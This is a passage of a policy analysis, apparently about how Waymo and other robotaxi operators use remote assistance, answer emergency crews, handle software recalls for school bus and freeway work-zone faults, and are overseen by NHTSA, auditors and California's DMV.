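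Two months after the blackout, Waymo told Senator Markey's office that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. This is compatible with what happened in San Francisco, because the "vast majority" is an average over all requests, and the ADS could still depend almost entirely on people for the one type that hundreds of cars send during a blackout. Many ordinary requests probably concern scenes that soon change, such as when a van pulls away or a gap opens in the traffic. But a dark signal stays dark, so the ADS may have no more information after five minutes of waiting than it had at the start.

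Waymo's other safeguards covered different failures. The company told the senator that work moves to another centre if one goes down, but there is no sign that any of its centres failed. They received too many requests. The cars are also designed to pull over if they lose their connection, but a car waiting in a queue for an answer may still have a good connection.

Passing an unanswered request to a second agent, as proposed earlier for the furniture van, would not have helped either, because the second agent would have been just as busy. The car needs a fallback it can carry out by itself once a time limit runs out. At a dark traffic signal, it might proceed as at a four-way stop if the way is clear, and otherwise move out of the junction and park.

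*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, who also wrote about the Cruise crash, gives three possible explanations. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, they might have rejected the agents' suggestions, or the company might have managed an overloaded queue badly. Waymo's account fits the third. The first may have contributed, since Axios reported that the power cut had also knocked out mobile networks, but Waymo's filing does not mention connection problems.

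Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If each request goes to whichever agent is free, one agent may clear a car to move while the car in front of it is still waiting for another agent. Someone has to decide which car to release first, which is hard for an agent who sees only one car at a time. He presents this as speculation, but the photographs from that evening make it plausible.

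He also draws the legal conclusion that a car's system arguably belongs at Level 3 of the SAE scale, not Level 4, if the car stops in a live lane to wait for advice when a human driver would not. Smith has argued for years that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. The classification matters more to regulators than to ambulance crews whose way is blocked, but his test is useful because it covers what the car does before help arrives, while companies tend to describe what happens afterwards.

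### The responder hotline

Between about 3 and 8 pm on the day of the blackout, San Francisco's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA says the dispatchers spent most of that time waiting, though it cannot document this in detail. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, few of them related to robotaxis. In the end, the mayor contacted Waymo directly.

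Firefighters who encounter a stationary Waymo robotaxi can try to wave it on with hand signals, which work only if the automated driving system (ADS) recognizes them. If that fails, they can try to speak to a Waymo representative through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the representative cannot move the car, Waymo may release it to the firefighters, who then drive it away. Both of these alternatives require someone at Waymo to answer.

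According to SFCTA, Waymo apologised at the hearing in March 2026 and said that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed its answers on the hotline. It did not explain why. Most likely the two services share staff, since the Event Response Team, which deals with police and fire crews, is part of the remote assistance staff. If so, the hotline is a poor backup for remote assistance, because a surge in requests can delay both at once.

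A small, separate hotline staff who take no requests from cars would remove that link. The dispatchers made 31 calls over five hours, about one every ten minutes, and most would have been short if somebody had answered promptly. Police officers and fire crews in the street may also have called, so the total may have been higher, but it was still small compared with the number of requests from the cars.

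The hotline had also failed before the blackout. On the afternoon of 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor. The company therefore had six months' warning that the hotline could fail when the city most needed it. Relying on the mayor to reach Waymo is also a bad safety mechanism, because a fire officer on Grant Avenue doesn't have that option.

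The city can also send messages telling companies to keep cars out of an area. It sent two about the fire near Grant Avenue, at 5:32 and 5:37 pm, but a Waymo car still blocked another fire unit on its way there. It isn't clear whether the car entered the area after the first message or was already inside. To help clear a car that has already stopped in the area, a message would also have to put that car at the front of the agents' queue.

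Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. Training works best when there is one procedure to learn, and Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, told Bloomberg that companies should agree on one way to immobilise a car, open its doors and reach its remote staff (republished in Transport Topics as *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*). He doesn't expect a firefighter to work out during a four-minute drive which company's car is in the road.

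Robotaxis have also obstructed emergency responders when there was no blackout. Officials in Austin said that Waymo cars got in the way of the response to a mass shooting in March 2026, according to a CNN investigation cited in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026). In July, NHTSA wrote to the companies that some cars had driven through emergency scenes and obstructed ambulances, and urged the companies to find solutions.

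### Waymo's changes after the blackout

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an alert that warns staff when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase, and a way for staff to mark a region as blacked out. Marking a region gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer requests.

The alert should help, but perhaps not much. Waymo dates the surge to about 5 pm and the suspension to 5:55 pm. An alert can shorten the time staff take to notice a problem, but not the time they take to decide what to do, and Waymo has not said how the 55 minutes divided between the two. Cars are also already waiting by the time requests surge. There were earlier signs, as the first traffic signals went dark at noon and Waymo's own facilities lost power at 3 pm. But power cuts are common and most stay small, so a company that withdrew its fleet whenever a junction went dark would often strand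 passengers unnecessarily.

Marking a blackout addresses the cause more directly, because cars no longer need to ask most of the questions. It also adds a control action that can go wrong in the usual ways. If staff draw the region too small, cars just outside it keep sending questions. A mark left in force after the power returns may give a car wrong information about lights that are working again.

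Junctions where police officers direct traffic are a harder problem. Waymo wrote that officers had to do this at some junctions on 20 December. A car that confidently treats such a junction as a four-way stop could drive against an officer's signal, a mistake that a remote agent might have caught. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026 partly because of how they handled manually controlled junctions.

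At the March hearing, Waymo also said that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a way to prioritise urgent problems. This would have helped the ambulance if the system had detected that the car was blocking it. But the company declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote staff it has for each car, or when it would have enough people to respond faster.

There is little public evidence of how well the changes work. Two later stalls in San Francisco had other causes, so they provide only indirect evidence.

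On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in The Machine Record's incident registry, places dozens of stuck cars near the Presidio, a park by the Golden Gate Bridge, and adds that some needed a tow. Remote agents cannot help a car with an empty battery, so the shortage this time was probably of tow trucks and drivers. An alert based on questions about dead signals would not have detected the problem. But because the fireworks were scheduled, managers could have kept cars with a low charge away from the area.

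The storm of 18 November 2026 went somewhat better. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes how several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams before Waymo paused the service. Waymo said that it had followed the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. This left fewer cars on the road that could get stuck. But unlike a storm, a substation fire isn't forecast, so the November response is little evidence of how quickly Waymo would react to another blackout.

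#### Stalls from lost connections

Wired reported that nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco in June 2022 after they lost contact with a company server. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars blocked streets in the city's North Beach district. Cruise said a music festival had overloaded mobile networks.

To a bystander, these stalls would have looked much like Waymo's, with a row of empty cars flashing their hazard lights. A second mobile network or a backup server might have kept Cruise's cars moving, and more agents would have shortened Waymo's queue, but neither remedy would have solved the other company's problem. A car is protected against both kinds of failure only if it can clear the road without any message from outside.

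### Calls about sleeping passengers

Robotaxi companies also call emergency services, and many of these calls are about passengers who have fallen asleep. A taxi driver can shake a sleeping passenger awake, but rider support staff can only talk through the speakers and look through the cabin camera. If the passenger doesn't respond, company rules often require staff to call 911.

While Cruise and Waymo were still running trials in San Francisco, city agencies complained to the state regulator that Cruise staff had called 911 about three unresponsive riders within a couple of months, according to Digital Trends' *Robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of*. Responders found that the riders were only asleep.

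Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, according to Transport Topics. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 in 2025, but San Francisco has not confirmed that number. Only about 3% of the Austin calls end with a trip to hospital. If the remote worker can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin dispatchers have to treat the call as a possible heart attack, which ties up a crew that somebody else may need.

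The calls could still be justified even though only three of the 99 people needed a hospital, because those three may have looked just like the other 96 in a camera image. An unnecessary call costs the company almost nothing, while a missed heart attack could lead to a death and a lawsuit. Most of the burden of unnecessary calls falls on the fire department.

The calls can also come too late to do much good. Ditto Kasendar, a designer in Los Angeles, fell asleep on a six-minute ride and woke when firefighters opened the door, nearly an hour after the trip had ended. A remote worker had tried repeatedly to wake him before calling 911. The delay did him no harm because he was only asleep, but the crew would have arrived far too late if his heart had stopped. A rule that makes staff wait before they call saves the fire department some work, but it delays help for the few passengers the rule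 is meant to protect.

This conflict would ease if rider support could reliably see whether a passenger was breathing. Staff could then send a company worker to wake a passenger who was breathing, and call 911 at once if they saw no breathing. Maxwell reports that Waymo says it has cut its emergency calls about passengers by more than 50%. The company may have found better ways to wake people, or its staff may wait longer before they call. To tell which, outsiders would need the number of calls per ride, the time from the end of the trip to the call, and the number of passengers who turned out to be ill.

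Smith told Bloomberg that a company loses much of its incentive to deal with a problem when someone else takes responsibility for it, and that local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving. He has a point about sleeping passengers, since a company that had to pay for each unnecessary call would probably employ people to knock on car windows. But a fee could also make staff hesitate to call for help when a passenger really is ill. The argument is stronger for stalled cars, which involve no patient. Waymo agreed at the March hearing that responders have to move its cars too often.

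In December 2025, a woman on her way to the hospital gave birth in a Waymo car in San Francisco. The car detected "unusual activity", and a remote worker checked on her and contacted 911.

Other calls involve the police. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Waymo had disabled a car and alerted officers because two 15-year-olds inside were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. In such cases, a rider support worker has to judge from a camera whether a gun is a toy, and arriving officers may know only what that worker has told them.

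## Depot work and software updates

Robotaxis return to a depot to charge, and depot staff decide whether each car is fit to go out again. Each decision normally affects one car, while engineers who release new software change how every car drives. In both cases, a mistake may not show up until days or weeks later, when the car is on the road and neither group is watching it.

### Depot and field crews

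Depot staff look after tyres, lights and windscreens, as an ordinary taxi garage does, but they must also maintain and clean the sensors. Software can easily detect a lens covered in mud because the picture goes dark. A thin film of road salt is harder to detect because it only reduces the picture's contrast, yet it may cause the ADS to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes a little later than it should.

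Calibration gives the ADS each sensor's exact position and direction. A knock or a new bumper can shift a sensor slightly. If the sensor points one degree off, the ADS places an object 60 metres ahead about a metre to one side, which could put a cyclist outside the car's path when she is in it. Several sensors usually cover the same area, so the ADS may be able to detect that their readings conflict. A remote agent would be a poor backup, because the 3D graphic on the agent's screen comes from the same sensors.

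Someone then has to release the car or hold it back. Holding back a sound car costs the company a few fares, while releasing a faulty one can cause a crash, though often only in combination with something else. Worn tyres may do no harm for a month, then add several metres to the stopping distance on the first wet evening. This delay makes it hard for a depot to learn from its mistakes, since an investigator will probably look first at how the ADS drove and may never ask who passed the tyres. A depot can also repeat an error across many cars. If a workshop sets up its calibration target in the wrong place, every car it calibrates that week leaves with the same fault.

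Staff also drive the cars by hand, in the yard and after breakdowns. As in remote driving, the risky moment is the handover back to the ADS. Retrieving a stranded car also endangers the crew, because the car is often in a traffic lane. Afterwards the car needs another inspection, even if it starts normally, because it may have damage that isn't visible from outside, for example from flood water.

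Outsiders can't easily judge how well depots do all this. Waymo told Senator Markey what kinds of workers it employs, but not what they check before a car leaves. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a contractor who worked at Waymo's San Francisco depots and had found human faeces on back seats. The account comes from one anonymous worker, in a publication openly hostile to Waymo. Still, if cleaning cabins takes up much of a shift, workers have less time for lenses and tyres.

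Crash records probably miss many depot errors. Because of the 30-second limit in NHTSA's reporting order, a crash in which a worker manually drives a car into a pillar may not appear in the federal data. Outsiders learn that a dirty sensor contributed to a crash on the road only if the company mentions it. Recalls concern defects that many cars share, so they would not normally reveal one badly inspected car.

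### Updating as a slow control loop

Engineers control the fleet too, but their loop takes weeks:

1. A car does something wrong, and the company finds out from its logs, a remote agent, a passenger, the police or a fine.
2. Engineers work out why.
3. They change the software, or managers change where and when the cars may drive.
4. Engineers test the change.
5. They release it to the fleet, usually in stages.
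6. They watch whether the old fault has gone and whether a new one has appeared.

Robotaxis that run the same software can make the same error, and a software update can correct it across the fleet. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other because both mispredicted the truck's movement in the same way. Waymo had corrected the whole fleet by mid-January 2024 and filed its first recall that February.

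#### New software, new questions

A software release can also change which questions reach remote agents. Suppose agents receive 100 questions an hour about whether a car may pass a stopped bus, and the right answer to 95 of them is "yes". Engineers then improve the software so that the ADS settles 80 of the easy cases itself. The agents now receive 20 questions an hour, but the right answer to five of them is still "no". An agent who answers "yes" out of habit would be wrong 25% of the time, up from 5% before the release.

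The agents would receive far fewer requests, but the average request would be harder. A manager who looked only at the number of requests could conclude that the job had become much easier and cut staff to match.

Software updates can also increase requests for remote assistance. If engineers make the ADS more cautious around cones, more cars will stop and request assistance. During a staged release, agents handle cars running two different versions, which may send the same request but respond differently to the agent's answer. Managers therefore need a forecast before each release of how many requests of each type it will produce.

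### Recalls as evidence

Most of what outsiders know about this loop comes from recalls. An American company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must write and file a report with NHTSA, and this legally counts as a recall even if no vehicle goes to a workshop. Because Waymo owns its cars, it can finish the repair before it files, so the date of a recall is a poor guide to when the cars changed. Waymo had updated all 3,067 robotaxis in the school bus recall before filing, but Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported that the recall had removed them from the road.

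An older example is Cruise's recall of 950 vehicles in November 2023, five weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The update was meant to make the cars stay put after some collisions where the old software pulled over. Nobody knows whether the fix would have worked, because Cruise never returned to driverless taxi service and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

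Cruise estimated in its recall report that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Such a crash would be extremely rare for a single car, as Cruise's chief executive had described it, but at that rate a fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's did by early 2026, would have one every 2.5 to 25 weeks. As a fleet grows, engineers have to fix faults that they could once have treated as too rare to matter.

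### School buses

Waymo's school bus fault began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The ADS already had features to keep it from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, and the release changed how it predicts other road users' intentions. Afterwards, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the ADS sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way while children might still be crossing.

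In this case, an accident risk arose even though no part was broken. Giving way to buses is sensible, and better prediction is normally an improvement, but combining them created a hazard. Engineers who tested the new prediction method only for accuracy could have missed it.

| Date | Step in the loop |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it: the first known case |
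| October | Engineers analyse a rise in such events and identify the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on an update outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The update reaches all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, for 3,067 vehicles |

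The loop took 56 days from the first known event to the last updated car: 38 until the committee's decision, six more until the first cars received the update, and 12 for the rollout. Noticing and understanding the fault therefore took longer than repairing it. Waymo's own monitoring picked up the event of 22 September, which led to no fine, but the company only later recognised it as the first of a series. NHTSA was slower to notice, and its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), gives media reports as the prompt.

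Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. If the fleet drove two million miles a week at the time, a figure assumed here for illustration, it received one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a trial of the August release on 100 cars would have produced about one citation every four months. Engineers who looked through the logs might have found the problem sooner, because the cars probably passed more stopped school buses than the police heard about. But a short trial on a few cars is a weak test for a fault this rare, and simulations of stopped school buses would have had a better chance of exposing it.

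#### Whether the fix held

The violations continued. In a letter quoted by GovTech, school officials described a Waymo car that passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. They wrote that the company's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had solved the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the query is not a finding and that the total number of incidents is not public.

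Without the total and the mileage, "most" is less damning than it sounds. The fault was widespread for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year after that. In an invented example with ten incidents before the update and 15 spread over the year after it, the weekly rate falls by almost three quarters, though the true numbers may look much worse. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation usually requires a camera or a police officer.

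The update may have fixed the fault that Waymo diagnosed and still left cars passing buses for other reasons. In Austin on 12 January 2026, for example, a car passed a bus because a remote agent gave a wrong answer, which no change to the priority-vehicle features would have prevented. Waymo's engineers defined the defect by its cause, which was that the software wrongly classified the car as being in the way. But a car that passes the bus endangers the children at the kerb whatever the reason, so a recall that removes one cause should not count as having removed the hazard.

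### Restrictions as a faster loop

Managers can restrict where the cars go much sooner than engineers can develop a fix. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The ADS detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and still drove in. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company restricted its whole fleet the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May, while engineers were still developing the final remedy.

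Managers can impose a restriction quickly because it works without anyone understanding the fault. But the ADS remains as likely as before to drive into deep water if it meets any, so the restriction's success depends on how well managers predict where the water will be. In November, cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco even though Waymo had reduced its fleet ahead of the storm. This shows how hard it is to keep a fleet out of water by planning alone, but it does not prove that the recall remedy failed, because the recall covers only higher-speed roads.

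### Freeway work zones

Waymo's trouble with freeway work zones is the clearest example of several rounds of the loop, because the company went through them within seven months. The spring dates in the table come from Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn dates come mainly from Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

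| Date in 2026 | On the road | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | A car drives past ramp closure signs into a work zone in Phoenix | |
| 19 April | Five cars do the same | Waymo begins a review the next day and restricts freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| 8 June | | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
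| 16 to 29 June | | All cars receive new software; freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entries into closed lanes | Waymo updates the software on 6 November |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, presumably among the eight | |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 | |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter coned-off lanes | |
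| 11 November | | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars Waymo from freeways |
| 19 November | | Waymo files a second freeway recall |

After the Phoenix events, Waymo took steps that included improving awareness of freeway closures, then lifted its restrictions. Its Bay Area cars later failed in a different way, in some cases because the ADS gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards and steered between the cones. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the seven cars, recalled that it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (Washington Times, 2026).

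The June software was meant to help the cars recognise work zones, give those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo finished updating the cars 11 weeks after the first event in Phoenix. In October the cars were entering closed lanes again. Waymo's published count starts on 1 October, so it does not show whether cars also entered closed lanes over the summer.

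The 6 November update was effective for three days at most. Waymo said it was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", which suggests that it worked at least partly by keeping cars away from closures rather than helping them recognise one. Like the flood restrictions, this approach can fail when the company does not know about a hazard, in this case a lane that a road crew has coned off.

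On several of these days, multiple cars made the same mistake. After the first car enters a work zone, Waymo can reroute the rest of the fleet, but only if someone or something recognises that the car is in the wrong place. If the ADS doesn't recognise the closure, it won't report it, and the next car may drive in too. The cars may also have arrived too close together for anyone to react, since Waymo's chronology gives no times of day.

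#### The part of remote staff

The clearest documented link to remote staff is in Waymo's description of the remedy. When Waymo first filed the June recall with NHTSA, it mentioned only "additional operational protocols". In the July version, it added that operational changes would "enable more Remote Assistance capability" if a car entered a freeway construction zone. Waymo did not explain what agents could do before or what they can do now, and it did not state in its chronology whether any of the 13 cars in the spring had requested help. Nothing in the chronology suggests that an agent sent a car into a closure.

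Agents probably had little chance to prevent the entries, because a car that fails to recognise a closure does not request help. Inside the closure, a car travelling at 65 mph covers almost 300 metres in ten seconds, so even a prompt answer can come after it has passed the workers. An agent is more useful once the car has slowed or stopped and needs a way out. The June software slows the car when it may be in a work zone, so it should make remote help more effective. It should also produce more requests, including some from cars that are not in a work zone.

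#### California's ban

The DMV's restriction took effect on 11 November and covers both Waymo's commercial permit and its driverless testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited repeated entries into active work zones despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on US 101 and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with at least 24 entries since April, several of them in groups.

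The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A state can close only its own roads, but the same software drives the cars in Arizona, Florida and Texas. If Waymo's national pause began only when the order became public, passengers outside California rode on freeways for about six more days with software that one regulator already considered dangerous.

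The ban was still in force at the end of November. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the new recall covers 4,488 vehicles and that staying off freeways is the only remedy so far. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The DMV has given no date for lifting the ban and first wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

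#### Officers who direct traffic

Waymo's other recall of 19 November concerned junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer before something briefly blocked its view of him. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped, so the car apparently treated the officer's signal as over once it could no longer see him. Unlike the outdated path in the furniture van example, this instruction lapsed too soon. Waymo completed the update on 6 November, so it is too early to tell whether it works.

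### Whether a fleet learns faster than human drivers

Supporters of robotaxis can reply that these recalls show that problems are being found and fixed. Waymo corrected 3,067 cars in 12 days, whereas a person who learns to stop for a school bus improves only their own driving. Hogan expects engineers to solve the remaining problems the same way, "recall by recall", as the cars meet new situations. Waymo also claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers.

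The argument is right about speed once engineers have a correct fix. No driving school could change how thousands of drivers behave in under two weeks, and human drivers still pass school buses illegally, as five of them did beside the Waymo car in Austin. But the argument leaves out that engineers first have to notice the fault and find its cause, and the freeway record shows that they can go through this more than once without removing the hazard. An update can also spread a new fault through a fleet as fast as a fix, whereas human drivers don't all develop the same fault at once. In September 2025, an update caused Waymo's cars to begin driving past school buses.

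Human drivers also start with knowledge that the cars lack. Hogan had never heard of a rolling roadblock when he first met one in California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police without needing to learn from an earlier mistake. If engineers can fix a problem only after it occurs, the first few cars to meet each new situation put their passengers and nearby road workers and children at risk.

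Waymo's crash figures measure how safely its cars drive overall, not how well its engineers correct a known fault. The company reported no collisions from the school bus fault or the autumn freeway events, so these cases barely affect the figures. A fault that repeatedly caused near misses would appear in crash statistics only after someone was hit.

A better measure would be how often the cars repeat a known mistake after an update. Waymo appears to have the data, since its engineers found the school bus fault by analysing a rise in the rate of cars passing stopped buses. If the company published that rate monthly, along with its software release dates, outsiders would not need to count citations to see whether the November 2025 update had worked.

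## Rules, industry standards and audits

Regulators, standards bodies and auditors make up the upper levels of a robotaxi service's control structure. They act through the company by setting requirements, demanding information or restricting its permits, rather than by answering cars' requests directly. Like any other controller, they need feedback, and most of it comes from the companies they oversee.

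| Body | What it requires | What it sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Safe vehicles, reports of crashes and defects | Company reports, answers to its investigators | Investigate, order a recall |
| NTSB | Nothing in advance | Evidence from its own investigations | Recommend changes |
| California DMV | A safety case, trained remote staff, fast answers to emergency crews | The safety case, crash and breakdown reports | Restrict, suspend or revoke a permit |
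| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | A passenger safety plan | Records of trips, incidents and stoppages | Approve or suspend passenger service |
| Cities | That cars keep out of an emergency zone | Emergency calls, reports from bus drivers | Close a zone, object to state regulators |
| Industry consortium | Nothing binding | What its members share | Publish advice |
| Private auditor | Whatever the chosen standard contains | What the client shows it | Report its findings |

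### The industry's best practice

The main industry document on remote assistance is SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023). The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an SAE programme, published it. The consortium's core members in 2023 included Waymo, Cruise, Zoox, Motional and Aurora, according to AutoVision News.

The 25-page best practice outlines how a remote assistance session works, gives examples of what may prompt one, lists data that could help the agent and suggests training to consider. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal to cite the best practice in United Nations guidance, explains that it also separates remote work with vehicles from remote work with people and divides each into narrower functions. An agent who marks a lane as closed thus has a different function from a colleague who calms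 a passenger, which is useful for a company that wants to train and count them separately.

SAE Update (2024) reports that the AVSC publishes a best practice only after all its members agree. Competitors are more likely to follow advice they have all accepted. But any member can block a requirement it could not meet, such as a maximum waiting time for a car that needs help.

In August 2026 the consortium added SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), which covers how companies train, qualify and assess remote assistants, and the human factors that affect their performance. Its stated aims include increasing public trust.

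Formal standards can go further by including performance requirements and test procedures, as BSI's *Remote support for low speed automated driving systems* does. That standard applies to low-speed Level 4 vehicles on predefined routes, such as shuttle buses, but not to robotaxis that choose their own routes across a city.

### What the TÜV SÜD audit could establish

In 2025 Waymo had TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audit its remote assistance programme against the AVSC's 2023 best practice. The audit included a site visit and found that the programme conformed.

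The audit has some value because an outsider checked that the programme existed in practice as well as on paper, which no reader of Waymo's blog posts can do. But an audit can be only as demanding as the document it measures against, and this one consists largely of outlines, examples and suggestions. An auditor can confirm that agents receive training without finding out how often they answer wrongly, and can confirm that a process for assigning requests exists without testing it with hundreds of requests at once.

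Waymo's agents later fell far behind on requests during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, and in January 2026 an agent gave the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin. Neither event shows that the auditors made a mistake, because a programme can follow best practice and still have too few agents for a blackout or show them a badly worded question.

A more informative audit would test performance. The auditors could check a random sample of logged answers against the video, insert recorded scenes with bad path proposals into agents' queues, and have the company run a surge drill at a time it did not choose. They would also need to publish the results, including the failures. Because Waymo was both the client and a member of the consortium behind the standard, publishing the method would make the audit more credible than publishing the finding alone.

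### California's rules for remote staff

California has the most detailed US rules on remote staff. The DMV adopted them on 28 April 2026. They are the department's most significant update since it first allowed driverless cars in 2018, according to background notes for a June hearing (California State Assembly, 2026).

The main provisions on staff are in California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, which treats remote drivers and remote assistants differently.

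| Requirement | Remote drivers | Remote assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Valid, and held for three years | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | None |
| Permit from the DMV | Yes | No |
| Training and certification for each type of task | Yes | Yes |
| Company must assess the risk of fatigue | Yes | No |
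| Must be able to stop the car and keep it stopped | Yes | Yes |

The stricter driving record requirement makes sense for someone who steers. The difference in fatigue requirements is harder to justify, since a tired assistant can misread a stop arm as easily as a tired driver can. The licence rule also does not resolve Senator Markey's complaint about Waymo's agents in the Philippines, because it requires a valid licence and a record of where the agent obtained it but does not specify a country.

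An agent must now be able to bring a car to a controlled stop in its path and prevent it from doing anything further by itself. This addresses a weakness exposed by the crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. But the rule does not require a car that has hit someone to wait for an agent's approval before moving, which would have mattered more in that crash.

A company must describe how it assigns requests and how it decides how many agents it needs at a given time. The regulations don't set a number of agents or a maximum wait. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its service poses no unreasonable risk. For remote assistance, the safety case must cover response times, the data agents see, average and maximum latency, and the tests the company ran to show that its service can cope with that latency. The DMV should therefore receive Waymo's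 maximum latency, which the company did not give Markey.

#### Answering emergency crews

Since 1 July 2026, companies have also had to certify that they can respond quickly to emergency crews. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers commercial service, requires someone who knows the car's situation to answer the emergency hotline within 30 seconds. The same limit applies when a firefighter calls through the car's speaker and microphone.

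This would have been a large improvement on the day of the power cut, when one dispatcher's call lasted 53 minutes. But the limit covers only the time to answer, and the regulations set no deadline for moving the car. A company could answer in ten seconds and then take half an hour to move it. If the hotline and the cars share the same staff, managers could also meet the limit by taking agents away from waiting cars, which would leave more streets blocked.

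City officials can now close an area to robotaxis electronically, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. During the power cut, San Francisco sent its first message about the fire near Grant Avenue at 5:32 pm, and SFMTA records that the first fire crew arrived at 5:36. Under the new rule, Waymo would have had to instruct its cars by 5:34, which would have left any car inside the area two minutes to get out before the crew arrived. A car already waiting for an agent might not have been able to leave in time.

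#### What the DMV can do

The DMV, which previously had to choose between a warning and a full suspension, can now reduce the number of cars in an area, limit operation to certain roads, weather or hours, or require a person on board. It can impose these restrictions immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. Paoletto reported that the department used the term "imminent hazard" in November 2026, when it barred Waymo from California's freeways. A company under such a restriction can demand a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

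The DMV can also question a company after any credible report of an incident, including one on social media, and require it to provide the software version and explain what went wrong. Misrepresenting safety information is grounds for immediate suspension. A company would now take a clear legal risk if, like Cruise, it played regulators a video over a failing connection and didn't point out the dragging.

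The data storage requirement still doesn't guarantee a record of events like the dragging in the Cruise crash. Cars must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, which in that case would have left out the dragging and made the company look better. Cruise had the later data anyway, and the DMV can request more than the required minimum.

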